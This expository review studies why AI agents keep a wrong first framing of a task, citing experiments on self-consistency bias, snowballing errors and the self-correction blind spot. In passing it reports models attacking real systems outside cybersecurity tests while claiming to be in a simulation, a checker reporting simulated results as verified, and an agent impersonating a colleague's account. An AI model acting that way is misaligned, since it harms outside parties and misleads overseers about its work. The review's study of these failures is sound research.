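# Getting AI agents to revisit a wrong early framing of their task

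## What a wrong framing is and what it takes to give one up

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reading the results. To choose its steps, it needs a working idea of what someone is asking it to do and what situation it is in. This idea is its framing of the task. An agent that starts with a wrong framing may work competently for a hundred steps on something nobody asked for. Reframing means giving up one framing for another, which is different from fixing a mistake within the current framing.

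*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, describes an agent controlling a robot that is told to "put the block in the mismatching bowl". The agent picks up a red block and puts it in a red bowl. The grasp and the placement both work, but the task has failed. The study's table of representative failures lists this case twice. One entry attributes the failure to a misread instruction, in which the agent understood the main action but missed the key word, "mismatching". The other attributes it to a false assumption, in which the agent took the scene for the common version of the exercise, where the colours should match. The block ends up in the same bowl either way, so the outcome alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

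### The agent loop and the context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a call to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user, which can take hundreds of rounds.

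Many agents also write out some reasoning before each action, a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (2022). The agent writes a thought, acts, receives an observation, and then writes the next thought. The thought itself doesn't affect the environment, so it produces no observation. If the agent writes "the block goes in the red bowl", nothing outside the model tests that sentence until an action depends on it. Even then, the environment may return no error when the agent puts a red block in a red bowl.

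The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output, including its own earlier output. Codex sends every request without relying on any memory of the previous one, so whatever the model is to know about the run has to be in that text. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the usual arrangement as a formula:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here C is the context at a given step, a is the action the model wrote, o is the observation that came back, and ⊕ means "add to the end". Codex also appends the model's reasoning. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. For the same reason, when a setting such as the working directory changes during a run, Codex usually adds a message about the change and leaves the earlier message unchanged.

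A misreading at the first step therefore becomes part of the input to every later step. A later correction adds to the context but doesn't remove the misreading. Gumaan measured one effect of this in six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the context contained a failed tool call and its error message, the probability of choosing that same call from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Today's leading agents use much larger models, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

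The context also has a maximum length. When a run approaches it, the harness can replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A model that writes the summary under a wrong framing might well leave out the details that count against that framing.

An agent can still correct a wrong framing. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on building personal agents, treats the loop as a way for the agent to correct itself, because an observation that contradicts its expectation can enter the next thought and redirect the work. The misreading and the evidence against it are then both in the context, and correction depends on which of them shapes the next action.

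### Wrong answers, wrong plans and wrong framings

A wrong answer can be a small mistake. One agent in the study by Wang, Bai and colleagues was looking for the total number of reviews in an online shop. It opened a product report, saw "126 records found" and misread 126 as the total. Someone could correct this by pointing to the line, and nothing else would have to change. A wrong plan takes more to fix. Another of their agents tried to stack blocks before clearing a space for them. It had the goal right but needed a different order of steps. In the case of the bowl, seeing more accurately and ordering the steps better would only get the red block into the red bowl sooner. The agent has to change its understanding of what the task is.

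An agent can take that answer from its surroundings with little help from the instruction. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx", left the rest of the context unchanged, and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld (a simulated household), 95% in WebShop (a simulated shop) and 37% in ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the state suggested a definite next operation, such as when it stood at a shelf with a book in hand, but 28.9% of the time when a choice was still open. A red block near a red bowl may suggest an action in the same way.

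An agent can also have a wrong framing of its situation. In 2026 Anthropic reported incidents in which its models, during cybersecurity tests, attacked real systems outside the test. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet. According to The Decoder, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Anthropic does not assume that the model believed this, since its actions were consistent with knowing that the setting was real. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still went ahead. The framing an agent states can differ from the one that explains its actions, so evidence about the first is only indirect evidence about the second.

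Checking the work step by step often fails to expose a wrong framing, because such a check usually compares a step with the plan or with the previous step. This run passes checks that the block is in the gripper, that the gripper is above the red bowl, and that the block ends up in the bowl. Only a check against the word "mismatching" can show that the run failed. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) proposes separate scores for an agent's goal, plan and actions. Under its grading rules, an agent that follows a flawed plan perfectly scores high on whether it did what it planned. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a harness that compares the finished product with the original request, because completing every subtask does not guarantee that the product meets the request.

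Failed runs tend to look fine at the end. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs labeled by human annotators. In 84.1% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step was correct when judged on its own. This figure covers mistakes of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of those mistakes were wrong framings.

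A separate checker does not necessarily help, because it may have inherited the same misreading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 44 of them, a checker approved something it should have rejected. Six of those 44 began with a manager agent passing on a garbled or substituted version of the user's request, so the checker could have been approving a good solution to the wrong task.

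### Four steps of recovery

For an agent to get out of a wrong framing, four things have to happen:

1. Evidence against the framing arrives in the context.
2. The agent notices the evidence.
3. The agent links it to the framing, and does not treat it as some smaller fault.
4. The agent changes its belief and also the work it has built on that belief.

Evidence against an error is often available early. For each of 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded whether anything in the trajectory (the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and observations) contradicted the error before the failure, and what became of that evidence. They found such evidence in 68 runs, and in 32 of those it was already present when the error entered. The bowl is such a case, since the instruction itself contradicts the error.

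In 41 of the 68 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. The same authors discuss an example from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It had received two observations that showed what was wrong, but it didn't react to either.

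In another 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents can also appear diligent when they notice a problem but don't connect it to their framing. In one of the systems, the coordinating agent had a loop detector that fired fairly often and led to new plans. Typically the new plan had the agents try a different action without correcting the mistaken belief behind the loop, and they soon entered a new version of it. The case of Mythos 5 and the calendar date is stranger, because the model did connect the observation with its framing but counted it as support.

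Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. The sample contains only failed runs, which excludes agents that noticed a problem and recovered from it, so the breakdown is better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often it succeeds. A language model did the annotation, and the authors have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators.

Changing the belief does not automatically change the work. The account under Alex Turner's name, for example, stayed renamed. Liu and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations that restate the task before every action, then swapped the task for a new one. In one case the model correctly restated that two cellphones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in the drawer, as the old task had required. For a coding agent, the work to change might include files, tests and messages already sent.

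An agent can also recover from a mistake without noticing it. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite an initial mistake. Software-engineering agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed problems the agents had missed in their reasoning. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. These figures again cover all mistakes, not just wrong framings. A failing test can expose a wrong framing only if the test's writer understood the task correctly, and an agent that writes its own tests may base them on the same wrong framing.

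Successful reframings are rarer in the published cases. One example is another of the Anthropic incidents, in which a different model was attacking what it took to be part of an exercise. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model stopped when it realised that it was in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, but it had already broken into a company's application.

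### Why persistence is often right

An agent should usually carry on. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, a correct step was followed by a wrong one only 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time in computer use. Most surprises also have small causes, such as a mistyped path or a missing program, and need only a small repair.

A puzzling observation can be evidence of a wrong framing even when the framing is probably right. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has the right framing in 95 runs out of 100, and that a puzzling observation turns up in 20% of the runs with a right framing and 80% of those with a wrong one. The observation is four times as common under a wrong framing, but it would turn up in 19 runs with a right framing and only 4 with a wrong one. An agent that dropped its framing every time would therefore be making a mistake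 in 19 cases out of 23. A better policy would be to reread the instruction, which takes little effort, and to reframe only if the second reading supports it.

An agent makes a false reversal when it abandons a correct framing. Wang, Bai and colleagues reproduce the end of a run in which an agent was writing the sizes of some text files into a table. A command failed because of its quotation marks, so the agent tried a simpler version. The system returned nothing, which is normal for a command that writes its output to a file. The agent then counted the files in an unrelated system folder and reported 162 as its final answer. The trace shows no reason for the switch, so the agent may have drifted to the new task without deciding to change. In a more deliberate kind of false reversal, a model gives up a correct reading because a user wrongly objects to it.

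Anything that makes an agent quicker to doubt its framing will help when the framing is wrong and hurt when it is right, and framings are probably right more often than wrong. In an experiment that includes only wrong framings, an agent that always abandons its framing would get a perfect score.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of why models persist in a wrong framing are useful mainly for their predictions. For example, if models persist because their own earlier words are still in the context, removing those words should help. Short-question experiments can test such predictions cleanly, because the researcher can change one thing, such as whether an early answer appears as the model's own or the user's, and hold everything else fixed. But a model that answers one question hasn't built any further work on its answer. Other experiments simulate conversations,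 and models do worse in them when the user reveals the task bit by bit. These are closer to an agent's situation because the model makes the early guess itself.

Experiments with agents add tools and consequences, and the researcher knows the right framing in advance, so they can score an agent's understanding separately from its success. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents had to restore simulated organisms to health and name the gene or signal at fault. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the right cause in 55% of them.

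Records of real use show what happens outside the laboratory, but only where somebody reacted to it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 coding sessions and counts a misunderstanding only when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back, so it omits misreadings the developer never spotted. Measurements inside a model may pick up a conflict that its written reasoning leaves out, but they require access to the model's internals and evidence that the measured signal affects behaviour. Training the model or changing its prompt or history is the most direct way to test a remedy. A change must be tried on right framings as well as wrong ones before it counts as a remedy.

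## Explanations for why a model keeps its first reading

An agent that has put the red block in the red bowl still has the word "mismatching" in its context. At least five things could explain why a model in this position keeps its first reading. Several may apply at once, but each implies that a different change would help.

| Explanation | What to change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats its own earlier text as evidence about the task | Remove the text | The model does better, whoever wrote the text |
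| The model favours what it has chosen itself | Keep the text but name someone else as its author | The model gives up the reading more easily |
| The training data hold few examples of self-correction | Add a word such as "Wait", or train briefly on corrections | The model corrects itself without any new facts |
| The model never notices the contrary evidence | Point to the evidence | The model changes its reading, even with its old text in view |
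| The model weighs the evidence reasonably | Supply stronger evidence | The model changes its mind about as far as the evidence warrants |

### Counting one's own words as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, gives a formal basis for the idea that a model treats its own text as evidence. They consider a model that has learned to act by predicting what an expert does. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model that sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there. If the model picks box 1 itself, at random, its choice is no evidence of where the prize is. But if it treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1.

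The authors trace the mistake to one term in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact about the task, a the action and o the observation that follows. When the expert acts, the right calculation is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

and when the model acts, it is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation do(a) marks an action the model chose without knowing θ. The term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knows θ would take that action, drops out because no such expert acted.

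The same mistake can undo a correction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task has two possible readings, A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3. The agent then observes something that has a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should fall to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 0.37$$

and B is now the better bet. But the context also contains the agent's earlier statement, "the task is A". Suppose the model counts this as an independent witness, four times as likely to make the statement if A is true. The probability of A becomes

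$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.112}{0.160} = 0.70$$

The statement has exactly cancelled the observation. But the agent made the statement only because A started at 0.7, and that figure already included all the evidence for it. If the agent repeated the statement in a later thought, counting it again in the same way would raise A to 0.90.

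Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer case with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run where the model counted its own choices as evidence, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Losing didn't correct the mistake because choosing a machine counted 6 to 1 in its favour, while a loss counted only 3 to 1 against it, so each losing round doubled the model's odds that this machine was the best. When the model didn't count its own choices as evidence, it found the best machine in all three runs.

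The theory also gives reasons to expect a small effect in some settings. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations soon outweigh the extra term if they are informative about the task. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) adds that further training on the right distribution of actions can remove the delusion. Developers train current agents on the agents' own actions, so only experiments can show how much of the effect remains.

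### When a model does better without its own replies

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) puts the practical claim as an inequality:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid \text{user messages, own replies}) < p(\text{correct} \mid \text{user messages})$$

The inequality means that, averaged over many cases, real models are more likely to respond correctly if they read only the user's messages than if they also read their own earlier replies. It can fail in any single case. It would never hold on average for a perfect reasoner, who could ignore whatever didn't help.

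Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that a model's earlier replies can mislead it, in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They used school maths problems that a user reveals over several turns, which lowers models' accuracy. Replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder restored some of the lost accuracy. They also had a language model examine 729 responses by GPT-5.2 in real conversations, and it judged that an earlier reply had misled GPT-5.2 in 14% of them. The most common form was "intent override", in which the model follows an assumption or task structure from its own earlier reply and misses the user's latest instruction. For example, when a user asked a smaller model to "reflect" on some code, it wrote another version instead.

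A long context can distract a model whatever it contains, so Huang and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is good evidence that the content of the replies matters, although some cases might have improved on any second attempt. The test can't show whether it also matters that the model wrote the replies, because replacing them removed both the claims and the model's authorship.

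The inequality is false when the right response depends on something that only the model's replies contain. A user who writes "sharpen sentence 2" is referring to a draft, and the model can't follow the instruction without it. The most extreme example in *Agentic Context Management* is a set of simulated calls to a telephone company's support desk. Three models completed between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full history and none without the assistant's messages. Those messages held the results of diagnostic checks, so without them the agents repeated the checks until they ran out of steps. Because this deletion removed observations along with interpretations, a cleaner test for agents would keep what the tools returned and remove only what the model wrote about it.

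Even in conversations where removing the model's replies helps, most of what it wrote may be harmless. The same researchers deleted 111 passages from 30 conversations, one at a time, and reran the final turn after each deletion. On average, a deletion raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and the effects were concentrated in a minority of passages.

### Snowballing

The best-known early finding on this subject concerns single answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. It said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677, though the product is actually 9,685. When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly said no.

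Zhang and colleagues proposed that once a model begins its answer with "Yes" or "No", the rest has to be consistent with that word, because developers train models to continue text coherently. They tested models on 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The questions were too hard to settle in one step, but the models answered "Yes" or "No" in the first word more than 95% of the time, before any working. The researchers then extracted the false claims with which the models justified their wrong answers and asked about each claim in a new session. GPT-4 identified 87% of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67%, so the models had much of the knowledge they needed.

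Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced errors, and eliminated them on the senator questions. Current models usually reason before they answer, so they now rarely commit to an answer in their first word. But in about 95% of the answers that were still wrong, the reasoning contained a false claim that the model could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Thinking longer at the start also can't always prevent the problem in agents, because they have to adopt some framing before they can act and may not see the observation that contradicts it until step 30.

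Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how one false claim affects the next in long factual answers from open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Between these two models, the rate of false claims after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but each mistake had a larger relative effect on what followed. Hard topics can also produce runs of errors, so Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by restricting the comparison to answers that contained both true and false claims.

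Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty about its next word rose sharply at the first false claim and fell by half within a single token (a word or part of a word). The model then continues fluently from the false claim, so a monitor that relies on this uncertainty would have very little time to catch the error. The model's disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve.

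A model can keep its first reading without any wish to be consistent. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing by associations between words that the model learned in training. Once "Lion King" is in the text, "Elton John" becomes more likely, and repeating a wrong answer makes that answer more likely in the same way.

### Consistency pressure and cognitive dissonance

People tend to bring their opinions into line with what they have already said or done, which is often called consistency pressure. Psychologists have competing explanations for it. Cognitive-dissonance theory, as *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024) summarises it, holds that acting against one's own attitude produces a state that people are motivated to resolve, usually by changing the attitude. Self-perception theory doesn't rely on such a state. It holds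 that people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, which is close to the idea that a model treats its own text as evidence.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried a classic dissonance experiment on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and was then told to ignore the essay and rate him. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position. In a second study with 900 trials, some prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay, while others told it that it could "freely choose" but that one kind would be more useful. After a favourable essay, the average rating was 0.85 standard deviations above the overall mean when the model was ordered to write it and 1.24 when it had a nominal choice. After an unfavourable essay, the average ratings were 0.91 and 1.08 standard deviations below the mean.

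Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift may be a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes more favourable text likely. They argue that this can't explain why choice made a difference, and they infer that the model has an analogue of the human self. Critics attributed the results to context window effects. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that their results do not indicate sentience and that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance.

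The offer of a free choice is also text in the context, though, and a model trained on human writing could have learned that people defend what they chose more strongly than what they were told to do. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. *A multilab replication* repeated a version of the human experiment in many laboratories and found that writing the essay shifted people's attitudes but having a choice made no significant difference. GPT-4o therefore reproduced a textbook effect that the people in the replication didn't show, and it may have learned the effect from textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises a related problem with its own experiments on personality. Its prompts described a character as comfortable disagreeing with others, and the experiments then measured disagreement, so the model may simply have been following instructions.

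Similar behaviour can have different causes. A person who defends an old opinion may be avoiding discomfort or embarrassment, but these experiments measured only the model's answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) infer a "drive for self-consistency" from choice-supportive bias, because the bias disappeared when they attributed the first answer to another model. That result is good evidence that the bias depends on who is said to have given the first answer. It doesn't establish a drive, since a model could have learned that one speaker's statements usually agree with each other.

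Earlier text can also mislead a model that didn't write it. In one experiment in *Agentic Context Management*, a separate reviewer had to restate what the user wanted. Letting the reviewer see the assistant's replies cut final accuracy on maths problems from 80% to 40% in a single trial. Asking it to use only the user's stated requirements didn't eliminate the drop. In some settings, though, a model seems to be influenced more by text it wrote itself.

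### Missing practice and missed evidence

A model may also keep its first reading because its training data contains few examples of anyone revising one. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the data used to train models to respond to users. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts are a rough measure of self-correction, because "However" has many other uses and reasoning transcripts tend to be long.

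If models keep a wrong first reading because they lack practice at revising it, they already have the ability, and a small intervention should bring it out. Adding "Wait" after an error greatly reduced what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, and so did brief training on corrections. But the errors Tsui tested were mistakes within an answer, such as a slip in arithmetic. An agent that has chosen the wrong bowl for a block could respond to "Wait" by correcting its grip on the block without reconsidering the bowl. The same prompt might also lead an agent to abandon a correct reading.

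The simplest of the five explanations is that the agent doesn't notice the evidence against its first reading. This fits most of the failed runs in which Wang, Wen and colleagues found such evidence. It doesn't fit the runs in which an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In those runs, pointing the evidence out again would probably have achieved little.

This explanation is hard to test fairly. A message such as "this result contradicts your assumption" directs the model's attention but also supplies the conclusion. Repeating the observation without comment would be a better test. *Agentic Context Management* cites earlier work in which models couldn't locate their own reasoning errors but could correct them once told where the errors were. In the paper's own experiments, adding a list of problems to the conversation helped, but replacing the old history helped more than adding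 the list on coding and database tasks. If attention were the only problem, the old replies should have done no further harm once the list was there.

### Reasonable persistence

A model may also be right to keep its first reading, given the evidence it has. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) gave successive GPT models a classic test in which people judge which of two bingo cages some balls came from. Accuracy rose from 63% for GPT-3.5 to 85% for GPT-4 and 94% for GPT-4o, which did better than people. Models of that period could thus combine a starting probability with new evidence when someone gave them both. The test didn't require the models to revise an earlier judgment of their own.

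Kumaran and colleagues varied the stated accuracy of an adviser who disagreed with the model. The model changed its answer more often when the adviser was described as more accurate, as it should. But it gave the opposing advice too much weight, lowering its confidence further than Bayes' rule would allow.

To call persistence a mistake, a researcher needs to know how confident the model had reason to be at the start. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.95 for A, the observation from the earlier example, which is four times as likely under B, lowers that to 0.83, and the agent should keep A. A second, independent observation of the same strength lowers it to 0.54, and a third to 0.23. If the agent still keeps A after the third, its starting confidence doesn't explain why. A reasonable agent would also reach the same figures whether or not its own statement "the task is A" was still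 in view, because that statement adds nothing to what it already knew.

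## Short-question experiments on whether models favour what they said before

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models become more confident in an answer when they can see that they already gave it. They asked two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and recorded the model's answer and the probability it gave to each option. They then sent a second prompt that repeated the question and told the model it could change its answer. This prompt showed the model's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

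The researchers could measure a language model's initial confidence and then remove its answer from the context, which is the model's only record of what it said. Psychologists can't run this experiment on people, who remember what they have just said.

The second prompt also described an adviser, another model trained on the same data, and gave its accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The researchers invented the adviser and wrote its answers to fit each condition. They put 2,000 questions to Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, in each of 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy.

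### What changes when the first answer is in view

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. If the advice was blank, it never changed an answer it could see. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, which means being more confident in an option because one has already chosen it.

The gap between the two percentages probably overstates the bias. A model that can't see its first answer answers the question afresh, and the researchers' settings left some randomness in its choices, so some of the changes are due to chance. A model that leaned slightly towards one option and always picked the likelier one would rightly never change its answer without new information.

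The model's confidence is better evidence of a bias. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new information about the city. Being asked twice doesn't explain the rise, because Gemma's confidence stayed almost exactly the same when the first answer was hidden and the advice was blank.

### Opposing advice counts for too much

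Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma with an ideal Bayesian, who combines the initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. Let p be the initial confidence in the first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the confidence should fall to

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

With an initial confidence of 0.8 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, this gives 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The ideal Bayesian loses some confidence but keeps the answer. Under the formula, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its initial confidence.

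Gemma switched much too readily when it couldn't see its first answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-choice question is only guessing, so the advice shouldn't change anyone's answer. Gemma still usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its confidence in its own was above 0.77.

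On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example above, a change that large would lower the confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37 and reverse the answer. Agreeing advice had only 1.1 times the effect it should have had. Gemma was therefore too confident in an answer it could see, but it also gave too much weight to advice that disagreed. This differs from confirmation bias, in which a person gives extra weight to evidence that supports their view.

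These two tendencies have opposite effects, and their relative strength differs between models. The table gives the share of answers that each model changed after opposing advice.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. With blank advice, it changed 35.2% of its hidden answers but only 0.7% of its visible ones. When it received an objection, however, it changed most of its answers whether or not it could see them. An agent that works alone for hours receives few explicit objections, so its situation is probably closer to the blank-advice condition.

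The invented adviser opposed the model's answer whether or not it was right. Because Gemma's first answers were right about three-quarters of the time, the advice was wrong about three-quarters of the time, even when the prompt gave the adviser an accuracy of 90%. Gemma had no information that would have shown this, but many of its switches must have been false reversals, so a high rate of switching wasn't a sign of good judgment here.

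### Copying and authorship

The model might keep a visible answer because it copies the text without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers is even, a task it could do perfectly. In one condition, they replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one and left the wrong answer visible. Gemma changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it wasn't just copying. But it still left an obvious mistake in place about a quarter of the time.

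Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge that the model has to recall from training. The researchers invented cities and put 400 pairs of names and latitudes into the prompt, so all the relevant information was in the context. Gemma still changed 33.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible. The bias therefore remained, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it was smaller than the original one.

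The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which Gemma never received about its own answers. Some of the difference could come from a sensible reluctance to trust a source of unknown accuracy. A fairer comparison would give the other model the same record as Gemma.

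*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is a close replication with newer models. The researchers presented each of the four options for multiple-choice exam questions in turn, either as the model's own answer or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. On average, six open models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

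Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between 135% and 243% when the user gave the answers, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so about their own answers. The size of the effect varied a great deal. When asked for a percentage, Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident in its own answers than in the user's, while Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points more confident.

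Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts the process that produced its answer, since it would have said something else if it hadn't been confident. This resembles the idea that a model treats its own words as evidence. The inference was plainly unsound in this experiment, because no model would have chosen all four options. The comparison has a small flaw, because the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The effect also appeared with the other measures of confidence, on maths problems and on questions without listed options.

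A model can also invent reasons for a choice it made by chance. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers had models play a game with a secret choice among ten numbered options. They used random sampling to pick an option and added it to the history. The models later preferred that option in about 99% of cases, as the game requires, but they also gave reasons for it, even though it had been picked at random. An agent's explanation of why it read a task in a certain way may therefore reveal little about how it arrived at that reading.

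### The same error in two places

The latitude experiment measures whether a model sticks to an answer that may be right, whereas Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* tests whether models correct an answer that is certainly wrong. It places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. In the simplest items, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the planted answer is 3. A model that corrects the user's error but not its own must have had the knowledge to correct both.

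Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's own response})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

A blind spot of 0 means it makes no difference whether the error is in the user's message or the model's own response, and a blind spot of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own response. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own response, which gives a blind spot of 0.57.

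The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was lower for Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%). On logic puzzles and object-tracking problems, it averaged 62.8% across four open models.

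The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error is its own rather than the user's, not the share of errors it misses. On the harder maths problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered from 38% of the user's errors and 8% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 79%. It failed on most of the problems even when the error was the user's.

The two versions differ in timing as well as authorship. A model that meets the error in its own response is partway through an answer and has to interrupt itself, whereas one that meets it in the user's message is starting a new turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two factors and therefore attributes the blind spot to "conversational role" instead of authorship. Steering two models' internal activity away from the pattern associated with their own role also made them correct errors more often.

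### "Wait" and a little training

Tsui tested single words such as "Wait" by adding them after the planted error and measuring how often the models reached the right answer:

| Change | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Add "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Add "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Add "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
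| Move the error to the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

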